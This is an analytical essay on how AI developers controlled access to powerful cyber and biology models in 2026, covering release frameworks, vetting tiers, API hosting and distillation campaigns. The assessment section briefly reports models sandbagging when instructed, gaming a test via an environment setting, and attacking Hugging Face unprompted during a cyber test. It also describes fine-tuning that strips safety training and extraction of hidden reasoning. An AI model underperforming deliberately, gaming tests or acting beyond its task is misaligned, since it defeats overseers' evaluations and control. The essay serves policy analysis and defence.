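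The release also exposed a gap in the rules. Outsiders can compare Astra's published test results with the Critical threshold, but OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework gives them no Critical standard for the safeguards, and the company keeps its full safeguards report private. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewriting was still under way. By late September, the company wanted to move the decision earlier still. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

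### If a rival releases first

The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

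Such a clause makes sense because, if criminals can download an equally capable model, OpenAI's filters mostly inconvenience honest customers, including defenders, and prevent little misuse.

"More protective than the rival" is a very low standard when the rival has no safeguards. If several companies adopt the clause, each can loosen its controls in response to the last and truthfully say that its own change made little difference. The company judging the risk also stands to gain customers. A second model can still add to the harm when an unsafe one is already available, because it may be cheaper, easier to use or better at the dangerous task. The public announcement is the most useful of the conditions because it lets outsiders dispute the decision. An independent assessment of the added risk would make the clause much safer.

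OpenAI did not rely on a rival's conduct to justify Astra's release. It argued that its own safeguards were sufficient.

### The case for open release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known version of this case. It focuses on marginal risk, the harm that open models make possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. It recommends that an assessor identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence that open models make things worse. The assessor should also ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. The paper reviewed research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found it insufficient to show how large the marginal risk was.

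This is a serious challenge to restriction, because a developer that skips the comparison can justify almost any control.

Openness also has benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. Researchers with the weights can examine a model's internals, repeat one another's experiments and publish the results without asking its maker's permission. Users with sensitive data can keep it on their own machines. Competitors can build on the model, so prices fall and fewer products share the same hidden flaw.

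A company that restricts a model decides who counts as a defender, and it earns money from the access it grants. OpenAI first gave access to Astra to a limited set of organisations and took extra steps to restrict access in countries it considered high-risk. A volunteer who maintains widely used software in one of those countries may need the tool as much as a bank does. OpenAI's customers cannot vote the company out, and a government that pressures it can influence who gets access worldwide.

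### The reply, and where the two sides part

Those who favour restriction object first that the baseline rises with each release. In the intrusion example, a model that adds five successes to the present total looks nearly harmless. But if four such models are released in turn, each passes the test and the total still rises by 20. Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake at any stage is permanent.

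OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that even a short delay has value because it creates a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use new abilities to repair systems before attackers have the same tools. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, but tests of Astra support it. The model found flaws in widely used software that its makers did not know about, and OpenAI and Irregular reported them privately. Publishing the weights that week would have given attackers a way to find the same flaws before anyone had repaired them.

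The reply is only partly convincing about outside scrutiny. OpenAI gave outside testers more access than ordinary customers get, and Irregular published a result that complicates OpenAI's own rating. But OpenAI chose the testers, and a few invited laboratories can't replace thousands of curious researchers.

Supporters of openness and supporters of restriction would both allow the download of a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have. When the evidence is missing, they disagree about what must be shown. Supporters of openness want evidence of added harm before a model is restricted, because restriction is certain to hurt research and competition, while supporters of restriction want evidence of safety before a release that can't be undone. They also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same ability, and about how long a restriction can last before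 open models match the restricted one.

For a model like Astra, the case for restricting access at launch is stronger than the case against, because a months-long delay does less harm than giving attackers a tool to use against unpatched software. That reason weakens as software makers patch the flaws and comparable open models appear, so a developer that restricts a model on these grounds should set a date to review the decision.

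### What governments ask for before release

In the United States, the federal review process is voluntary. Under an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency develop benchmarks for deciding which models are advanced enough to cover. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), developers can submit such models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", whom they can choose with the government. The 30 days are therefore counted back from the first outside access, which may come well before public release. The benchmarks are classified, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes, so the public can't check how well they measure danger.

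Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* reports that the administration had considered a 90-day review, and that the order expressly rules out using the order to create a licensing requirement. It also warns that companies that refuse to take part could still face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation. The process can build on earlier agreements, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026), under which a federal centre tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the voluntary framework was complete. On 29 September the White House added another order and an accord with industry. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*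 (2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them.

The European Union asks for more documentation through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary but gives companies a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must write a framework for managing severe risks. Before it puts one of the most capable models on the European market, it must also report to the EU's AI Office on the risks it found and why it considers them acceptable.

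California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, along with a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both the Californian and the European rules. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. A model could therefore be a legal concern without coming near that threshold.

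None of the three requires a developer to wait for official approval. They can improve the evidence behind a decision, but the developer still chooses how much to restrict the model.

### How the assessment goes wrong

The most common error is to test a version of the model that refuses some of the questions. One of Astra's biology tests had 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a warning level of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, a deliberately pessimistic figure. A large gap between the two scores shows that the first mostly reflects the model's refusals rather than its knowledge. Testing a version trained not to refuse can then give a better estimate.

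Judging only the default configuration leads to a similar mistake. On a set of tasks that involved writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. A developer that tested only the ordinary version would know very little about what an intruder could do with a stolen Daybreak account. Running the same tasks on every version available to any customer reveals the error. The Preparedness Framework also calls for a new assessment when OpenAI makes a major change in access, such as letting customers retrain a model.

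Other errors make a model look more dangerous or more capable than it is. Some early versions of Astra inferred the number of correct answers in a protein test from the name of a setting in the test environment. OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts and has retired the test. Astra's first successful browser attack also looked better than it was until experts noticed that protections were missing. Only the second attempt, on the official release, settled how capable Astra was at this task.

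A model that deliberately performs badly is harder to catch, because a low score looks the same whether the model is unable to do the task or is failing on purpose. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could underperform undetected when instructed to. The Preparedness Framework calls for either finding a test that overcomes this problem or assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

Testing with the safeguards off is also dangerous. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cyber test for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. Nobody had told them to attack the company. A developer therefore needs secure isolation and live monitoring before it takes the second step of the procedure, even if it never intends to release the model.

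## Choosing who gets in: waitlists, vetting and trusted-access tiers

A developer that reserves a model, or its strongest abilities, for selected users may use an application process to slow its growth, confirm who applicants are, or find out what they intend to do. The form may look much the same for each purpose, but the evidence collected and the protection it gives differ.

### Queues, identity checks and purpose checks

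| Gate | What the provider asks for | What the answers can reveal | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | Contact details, sometimes a sentence about plans | How many people want access | An email address and patience |
| Identity check | An official document, and proof that the applicant is its owner | Name, age, country, and any earlier ban under that name | Another person's documents or a willing accomplice |
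| Purpose check | Employer, past work, intended tasks, and authority to do them | Whether the stated use is plausible and fits the applicant's record | A credible organisation, or a job inside one |

The sign-up process on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* page is close to a pure queue. Organisations sign up, and Anthropic contacts those that may be eligible. Suppose 10,000 people join a pure queue, 20 of them are malicious, and the provider admits 1,000 at random each month. On average, two malicious users get in each month, and all 20 are in after ten months. The queue gives the provider time to improve its filters and monitoring, but it doesn't screen out malicious applicants.

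A malicious person with a clean record can pass an identity check using their own documents. The check is more useful after misuse, when the provider wants a ban to last or the police need a name. OpenAI also makes individuals in its cyber programme sign in with a physical security key, which makes it more likely that the person using the account is the one who passed the identity check.

Purpose is harder to check because the provider has to judge a plan. In biology, the provider can also examine a laboratory and its safety record, which are much harder to fake than a research plan. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. Security researchers often need only a laptop, so a provider has to rely more on their employer, their published work and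 their permission to test particular systems.

Providers also ask for signed statements, called attestations. The terms of OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* include a declaration that the information on the intake form is accurate and complete. They also require the customer to pay for third parties' losses if someone misuses the customer's access credentials. These terms won't stop an applicant who is determined to lie, but they give honest institutions a financial reason to monitor their staff.

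### What a fairly good check lets through

In this invented example, 10,000 people again apply and 20 are malicious, but the provider now runs a check that rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones. The check stops 16 malicious applicants and lets four through. It also turns away 998 of the 9,980 honest applicants, or about 62 for every malicious one it stops.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much damage one malicious user can do. Cutting the number of spammers from 20 to four probably removes most of the spam. But four people who can each find a flaw and use it against thousands of machines may do nearly as much damage as 20, so the provider still needs its other controls.

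Rejected applicants can try again. If all 16 return under new names and the check works no better than before, about three more will get in. An identity check helps by making a new name harder to obtain, even though it can't reveal intentions. The provider could help the 998 honest applicants by explaining what was missing and letting them appeal, although the explanation would also help an impostor prepare.

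### The programmes of 2026

| Launch | Programme or release | Who chose the users | What the users got |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Trusted Access for Cyber | OpenAI, with automated identity checks for individuals | Fewer blocks on security work |
| April | Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview |
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol, first release | The US government | Early use of the model |
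| August | Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red | OpenAI, from applications | Looser safeguards and, in Red, specialised cyber models |
| September | Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government | The biology abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| September | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Google's most powerful model |

OpenAI began with a broad programme and later added stricter tiers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained that its new safeguards might interrupt legitimate security work. People who verified their identity would face fewer interruptions, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invite-only programme. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained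 to refuse fewer requests, though OpenAI offered it first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a flaw that was already public. A user asks for a working demonstration of the flaw, which a defender might need to confirm a repair worked. GPT-5.5 refuses by default. With trusted access, it writes the demonstration but won't help the user try it on a live website, while GPT-5.5-Cyber will. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test of skill.

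In August, OpenAI reorganised the levels into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Blue removed the filters that screened cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had also learned to refuse some of them. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do some specialised tasks better.

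The gap between the Blue and Red tiers was very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% through Red. These requests included getting past a login and chaining several flaws into one attack. Blue is meant for code review and incident response, and OpenAI chose requests well beyond that, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how useful Blue is for its intended work. It does show that the restriction on access to Red was the one that mattered for the most dangerous work.

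An individual who wants Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, set up at least two secure ways to sign in, including the hardware key, and then verify their identity. OpenAI may still refuse. It asks organisations about their security capabilities, the work they want to do and the workspace they will use. Red requires stronger verification, and individuals can't apply for it, though a few have access as exceptions. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. Even approved users get the standard safeguards until someone turns Daybreak on, and they are not allowed to pass access on to their own customers.

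Blue approval also brings fewer benefits with the newest models. As of November 2026, OpenAI gave Blue customers Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only with standard safeguards and reserved reduced refusals for Red. It was working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April, restricting Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to secure important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* put the number of organisations at about 40. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) listed eight large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations.

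According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company extended Glasswing to roughly 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and later let security teams apply for advanced abilities through its Cyber Verification Program. In October, Anthropic added three tiers to the programme and moved Glasswing's members into one called Specialized Access. By the end of the year, the two companies had similar systems, in which anyone could apply but the strongest models required further approval.

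Anthropic's biology programme was narrower at first. The public Fable 5.1 model still diverts life-science research questions, so scientists who want the stronger model's answers have to go through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. Approved scientists get safeguards designed for professional research, while all other safeguards stay in place. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 in the same way.

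Google also held back its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it said it would make only a limited release for now, not a public one, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### When the government approves the customers

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, which had asked it to limit the release. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) put the number of customers at roughly 20. OpenAI had not named any of them. Officials were still working out how the voluntary reviews under that month's executive order would operate.

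OpenAI complied but said this kind of government access process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It called the arrangement a temporary step before wider release in the coming weeks, and later opened Sol to ordinary customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-author of a bill to regulate AI, objected more strongly, saying that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model, without any law, process or oversight.

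One argument for government involvement in vetting is that intelligence agencies may know that an apparently respectable applicant is a front for a hostile state, while a company selling access has a commercial reason to approve it. But applicants who don't know the criteria can't show that they meet them, and a government that approves customers one at a time can reward its friends. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address much of both problems while still using what the agencies know.

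OpenAI's programme is open to a milder version of the same complaint. In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Axios reported that OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin had said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Yet by November OpenAI was also weighing each applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That is reasonable when access is scarce, but it requires someone at OpenAI to judge which applicants should win access.

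### The argument for letting defenders in first

Policy researchers who favour giving defenders a head start call the strategy differential access. They argue that denying dual-use abilities to all customers slows attackers only for a while, because attackers can turn to open-weight models and capable states can steal or build stronger ones. It also leaves defenders without the tools to prepare. Defenders are often slow to adopt new tools anyway, especially in schools and hospitals that already struggle with ransomware. The researchers therefore want developers to work out who can do the most good with a model and help them use it.

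The riskier the model, the more a developer should restrict access. It can promote a low-risk tool to everyone and vet the users of a riskier one. If a model's abilities rival a state's, the developer would refuse access by default and admit only a few users. To choose among defenders, it would consider how securely each can handle the model and how many other people depend on that defender's work. On the second criterion, a maintainer of software that runs on millions of machines ranks above an equally honest small business that protects only itself, because one repair to the software protects everyone who installs it.

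This is a good argument for a temporary head start, provided that defenders can use the time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that models like Mythos find. Giving the model to more people who look for flaws will not help much if those who repair them are already overwhelmed. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone slow to install it at risk. A head start is therefore most valuable to organisations that can both find flaws and distribute the repairs, and less valuable to, say, a bank that can only report a flaw in someone else's product and wait for a fix.

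The strategy also partly conflicts with itself, because a careful developer wants users who can keep a dangerous model secure, and these are usually the organisations that already have the best defences. For example, a rural hospital needs more help than a large bank but is a riskier place to put the model.

### Who gets left out

The early lists favoured large companies. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up to support its programme, and eight of them were banks or investment firms. Small companies can object that they run the same kinds of software and have nobody on duty when a flaw becomes public outside working hours. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the same post, and its $10 million in credits went first to smaller specialists, including Semgrep and Trail of Bits.

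OpenAI's more ambitious remedy was to let security companies use the models on behalf of their customers. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reported 16 partners at the August launch. A small firm can hire one of them to test its systems without applying for access itself, and under the terms in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner keeps control of the model. This limits the number of places the model could escape from, but a firm that couldn't afford a security consultant before may still be unable to. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* addresses cost more directly by committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad.

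Independent researchers have a stronger complaint. People outside the affected company find many serious flaws, yet an individual can apply only for Blue. The best reply is that organisations are more accountable. They can assign access to named staff, investigate a suspicious employee and pay damages, while a lone researcher may have no one watching. That justifies asking individuals for more evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws or a sponsor who will answer for them, but it is a weaker reason for denying them any route to Red.

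Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers grants to help people who maintain open-source software, often as unpaid volunteers. The grants are for repairing flaws in widely used projects and for automating that work so that others can copy it, starting with a few large pilots. A separate product, Claude Security, scans a customer's code with a Mythos model and suggests repairs for a person to review, so the customer gets the results without general access to the model.

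A provider can also require approval for fewer tasks. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it began letting ordinary users search for software flaws, while still diverting requests to build attacks that exploit them. Researchers who only wanted to find and report flaws no longer needed approval. This probably helps people who can't produce the right paperwork more than a quicker application form would, but it works only where the provider can separate the useful task from the dangerous one.

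Exclusion by country is the hardest kind to fix. Mythos 5.1 went first to a set of US organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to add more, including international partners. American companies can check employers and documents more easily at home, and they have to obey US export rules. They may also fear that a foreign government will force a firm there to hand over its access. A power company abroad that is left out still faces the same attackers. It eventually gets repairs made to shared software, but not to software that only it uses.

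Governments can sometimes negotiate access. On 23 September, OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine clearly needed the help, as its national response team had handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems and the energy sector. The offer also depended on an American company being willing to help Ukraine's government. A security engineer in a country on bad terms with the United States has no comparable way to get access.

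Even favoured users face restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

### The people who used Mythos Preview without permission

Project Glasswing had one of the shortest access lists of the year, but it failed to keep outsiders out. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and on a person who asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisal.

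SiliconANGLE reported that the group got in through one forum member's job at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

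The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, so its access is hard to doubt. The source also said that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity, reportedly to avoid detection. If true, that is reassuring about the harm done, but it raises a concern about monitoring, because a provider that looks mainly for dangerous requests may not notice intruders who make harmless ones. The group could have started making dangerous requests at any time during the two weeks before the report.

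Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the attack had not needed to be sophisticated, and that the controlled release had failed "at its weakest link". Tim Mackey of Black Duck, another security company, thought outsiders had taken Anthropic's publicity as a challenge to get in. Both comments are plausible. Anthropic had said publicly that the model was too dangerous to release, and then had to rely on everyone with access to protect it, including people at companies that were not using it to secure their own software.

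A short list of approved organisations gives less protection than it seems to, as a second example with invented inputs shows. A provider vets 40 organisations, all of them honest, and each gives access to 500 employees. If each of those 20,000 people has a 0.1% chance over a year of having their access compromised through carelessness, theft or bad judgement, the expected number of exposures is 20. Better vetting of the organisations would not change this result, because all 40 are already honest.

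Cutting the number of employees with access would help much more. With 20 users per organisation, the expected number of exposures falls to 0.8, although the chance of at least one is still better than even if the risks are independent. The provider can also make each exposure less likely. SecurityWeek reported in August that Anthropic was expanding Glasswing to organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. A provider that takes these precautions with customers should hold its contractors to the same standard, since they may have access before any customer does.

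## Hosting the model behind an API

The forum members who got into Claude Mythos Preview could use the model, but nobody has reported that they obtained its weights. Anthropic could therefore stop them by cutting off their access. A provider that hosts its model can do this to any user, including those whom vetting should have kept out.

### What the host controls

A customer's program sends each request with a key that identifies the account. The host's servers check the key and count the request against the account's rate limit. They may run one filter on the request before passing it to the model and another on the answer before sending it back. They can also log the exchange. The customer can't reach these servers, so they can try to fool a filter but can't delete it. If the host cancels the key, the next request fails. Withdrawing the model or repairing a filter affects everyone at once,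 as with Fable 5.

With a download, the developer's main remaining control is over who gets the file in the first place.

### The gate on Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It reviewed researchers' applications for the weights case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

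Meta may have judged almost every applicant correctly, but when users hold the weights, a single leak can make the model public for good. In the earlier example, 20 of the 20,000 approved users had their access compromised. If the model were hosted, the host could close those 20 accounts.

Meta still allowed downloads after the leak, and in July 2023 it offered the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence. A similar leak would matter far more with a model that can break into hardened software.

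### What each feature of an API exposes

A language model chooses each token from a list of candidates, each with a probability. An API can return the chosen tokens alone or include the probabilities. Honest developers use the probabilities to judge how confident a model is, as OpenAI asked GPT-3 customers to do with its content filter. The probabilities also help anyone trying to copy the model. If the model labels an email a complaint, the probabilities might be 70% complaint, 25% question and 5% praise, which gives a copier more to learn from than the label alone. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind and colleagues used this kind of information to recover one complete layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. One layer is far from a working copy, but OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

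Many customers also want fine-tuning, which is further training on their own examples. The host can offer this without releasing the weights by training a private version on examples the customer uploads and running it on its own servers. But fine-tuning can weaken the refusals the developer taught the model. In 2023, a Princeton-led team undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's API, for less than 20 cents. Even harmless examples weakened the safety training somewhat. Ansari notes that fine-tuning removes controls inside the model but controls outside it can survive. A host can therefore screen the uploaded examples, test the new version before a customer uses it, and keep its filters running around it.

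Tool use lets a model search the web, run code or operate other software. When the tools run on the customer's computers, the host can read the model's instructions and the results it gets back, but it can't check what the tools actually did. The instructions also give text another way to leave the host. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI now scans these instructions for pieces of the model's private reasoning.

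An agent may take hundreds of steps over several hours on a single instruction. Each step can look harmless even when the steps together amount to an attack, so the host has to assess the whole task and be able to stop it midway. The work also has to carry over between requests, so a customer's program may store the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form and send it back later. People trying to copy OpenAI's models exploited this feature in July 2026.

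### Resale: who knows the user and who can act

Many people reach a hosted model through another company, which may know them much better than the developer does.

| Route | Who can identify the end user | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | The developer, if the account details are genuine | The developer can close the account |
| An application built on the API | The application's maker | The maker can ban one user; the developer can block requests or suspend the application |
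| A cloud provider | The cloud provider | The cloud provider can close the account, sometimes on the developer's evidence |
| An aggregator selling many models through one service | The aggregator | The aggregator can ban the user; the developer can cut off the aggregator |
| An unauthorised proxy | The proxy's operator, if anyone | The developer can ban the proxy's accounts when it finds them |

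AI Dungeon's players reached OpenAI's model through an application run by Latitude. OpenAI could detect the abusive stories, but it needed Latitude to deal with the players. If an application attaches a coded identifier to each user's requests, the model's developer can block one person without learning their name, provided that the application assigns the codes honestly.

In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI describe how Chinese companies that copy American models exploit these gaps. Some aggregators automatically obscure details about their users, and the copyists' software switches to another route when a provider blocks one. A single company may see too little of the traffic to recognise the campaign, so the agencies want model developers, clouds and aggregators to compare records. OpenAI and Microsoft were already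 banning suspected copyists together in early 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*.

### How answers become training data

About ten days after the LLaMA leak, a Stanford team showed how cheaply one model's answers can improve another. The team paid less than $500 to generate 52,000 instructions with answers through OpenAI's API, and less than $100 to train the smallest LLaMA model on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions, whereas LLaMA had been built to continue text.

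Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills with little loss of performance, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Adversarial distillation uses another company's model as the teacher without permission.

A distiller writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, collects the teacher's answers and discards the bad ones, for example by running code to check that it works. It then trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability *q*, the penalty is −ln *q*. A probability of 20% gives a penalty of 1.61, and a probability of 80% gives 0.22. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over millions of tokens, so the student becomes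 more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

The teacher model can also grade the student model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, used Claude to grade answers against set criteria. Those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Other distillers generated many tasks for a student model to train on.

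Any of these requests could come from an honest customer. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

| Reported by | Operators named | Accounts | Volume |
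|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, June | People affiliated with Alibaba | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June |
| OpenAI, September | People working for Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July | 16,000 matching prompts on 24 and 25 July |

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges in the February report, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign,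 MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The Alibaba figures in Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* show why a rate limit on each account does so little. Over the 45-day campaign, the average account sent about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. In OpenAI's case, 4,000 users sent the 16,000 prompts, an average of four each over two days.

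OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a more selective operation, which targeted protected reasoning. This is the record a model makes while working through a task, and it contains information that the final answer leaves out. The operators exploited a flaw in how the API separated conversations to make the model reproduce the reasoning as readable text. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that OpenAI noticed low-level activity on 1 July and fully disrupted the operation on 28 July. OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened sign-up, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw.

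The evidence that large campaigns took place is stronger than the public evidence about who ran each one. Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, as Johnson pointed out. The American agencies made the same general accusation against six Chinese companies, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips, which would hold back its competitors.

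### Defences, and what they cost customers

Anthropic first responded by building classifiers for suspicious patterns, sharing technical indicators with other companies, and strengthening checks on the accounts that fraudsters most often exploited. These accounts were for education, security research and start-ups, so honest students and small firms faced the stricter checks too. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to access.

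By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic were both concentrating on protecting their models' reasoning from distillation. OpenAI had found that student models trained on a stronger model's exact reasoning did better on security tasks than copies of the same student trained on summaries, which suggests that hiding the full reasoning removes some of the most useful training data. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99%. OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks designed to extract reasoning from earlier prompts. O'Shei reports that the attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

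A partial defence is more useful against distillation, which takes many examples, than against someone who needs only one dangerous answer. If OpenAI's rates held outside its tests, 100,000 attempts would have yielded 54,000 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 200 from the newer one, too few to teach a student model much. But distillers will look for methods that the tests left out, and a company can count only the harvesting it detects.

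OpenAI also bans coordinated accounts in bulk, thousands a week and sometimes tens of thousands, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the company's November report. Banning a whole network at once makes the accounts more expensive to replace, but could also catch an honest customer who shares a proxy with distillers.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. An agent's reasoning is often the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and someone who can't read it may notice only after the damage is done. This is a real drawback of hiding reasoning. The host can still monitor it, but knows less than the customer about what the agent was supposed to do.

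The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less. This is risky because an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without being warned. The agencies report that distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, which most ordinary customers don't do. A visible refusal reveals more to the distiller, but an honest customer can appeal it.

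### What distillation copies

Distillation transfers a teacher model's behaviour on the kinds of task the distiller asked about, but not its weights, and the student may remain weak on anything the prompts left out. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley found that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style and were liked by human raters, but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT in factual accuracy. Those models learned only from answers. Distillers in 2026 start with much stronger students and also collect reasoning and grades, so they can probably copy more than style.

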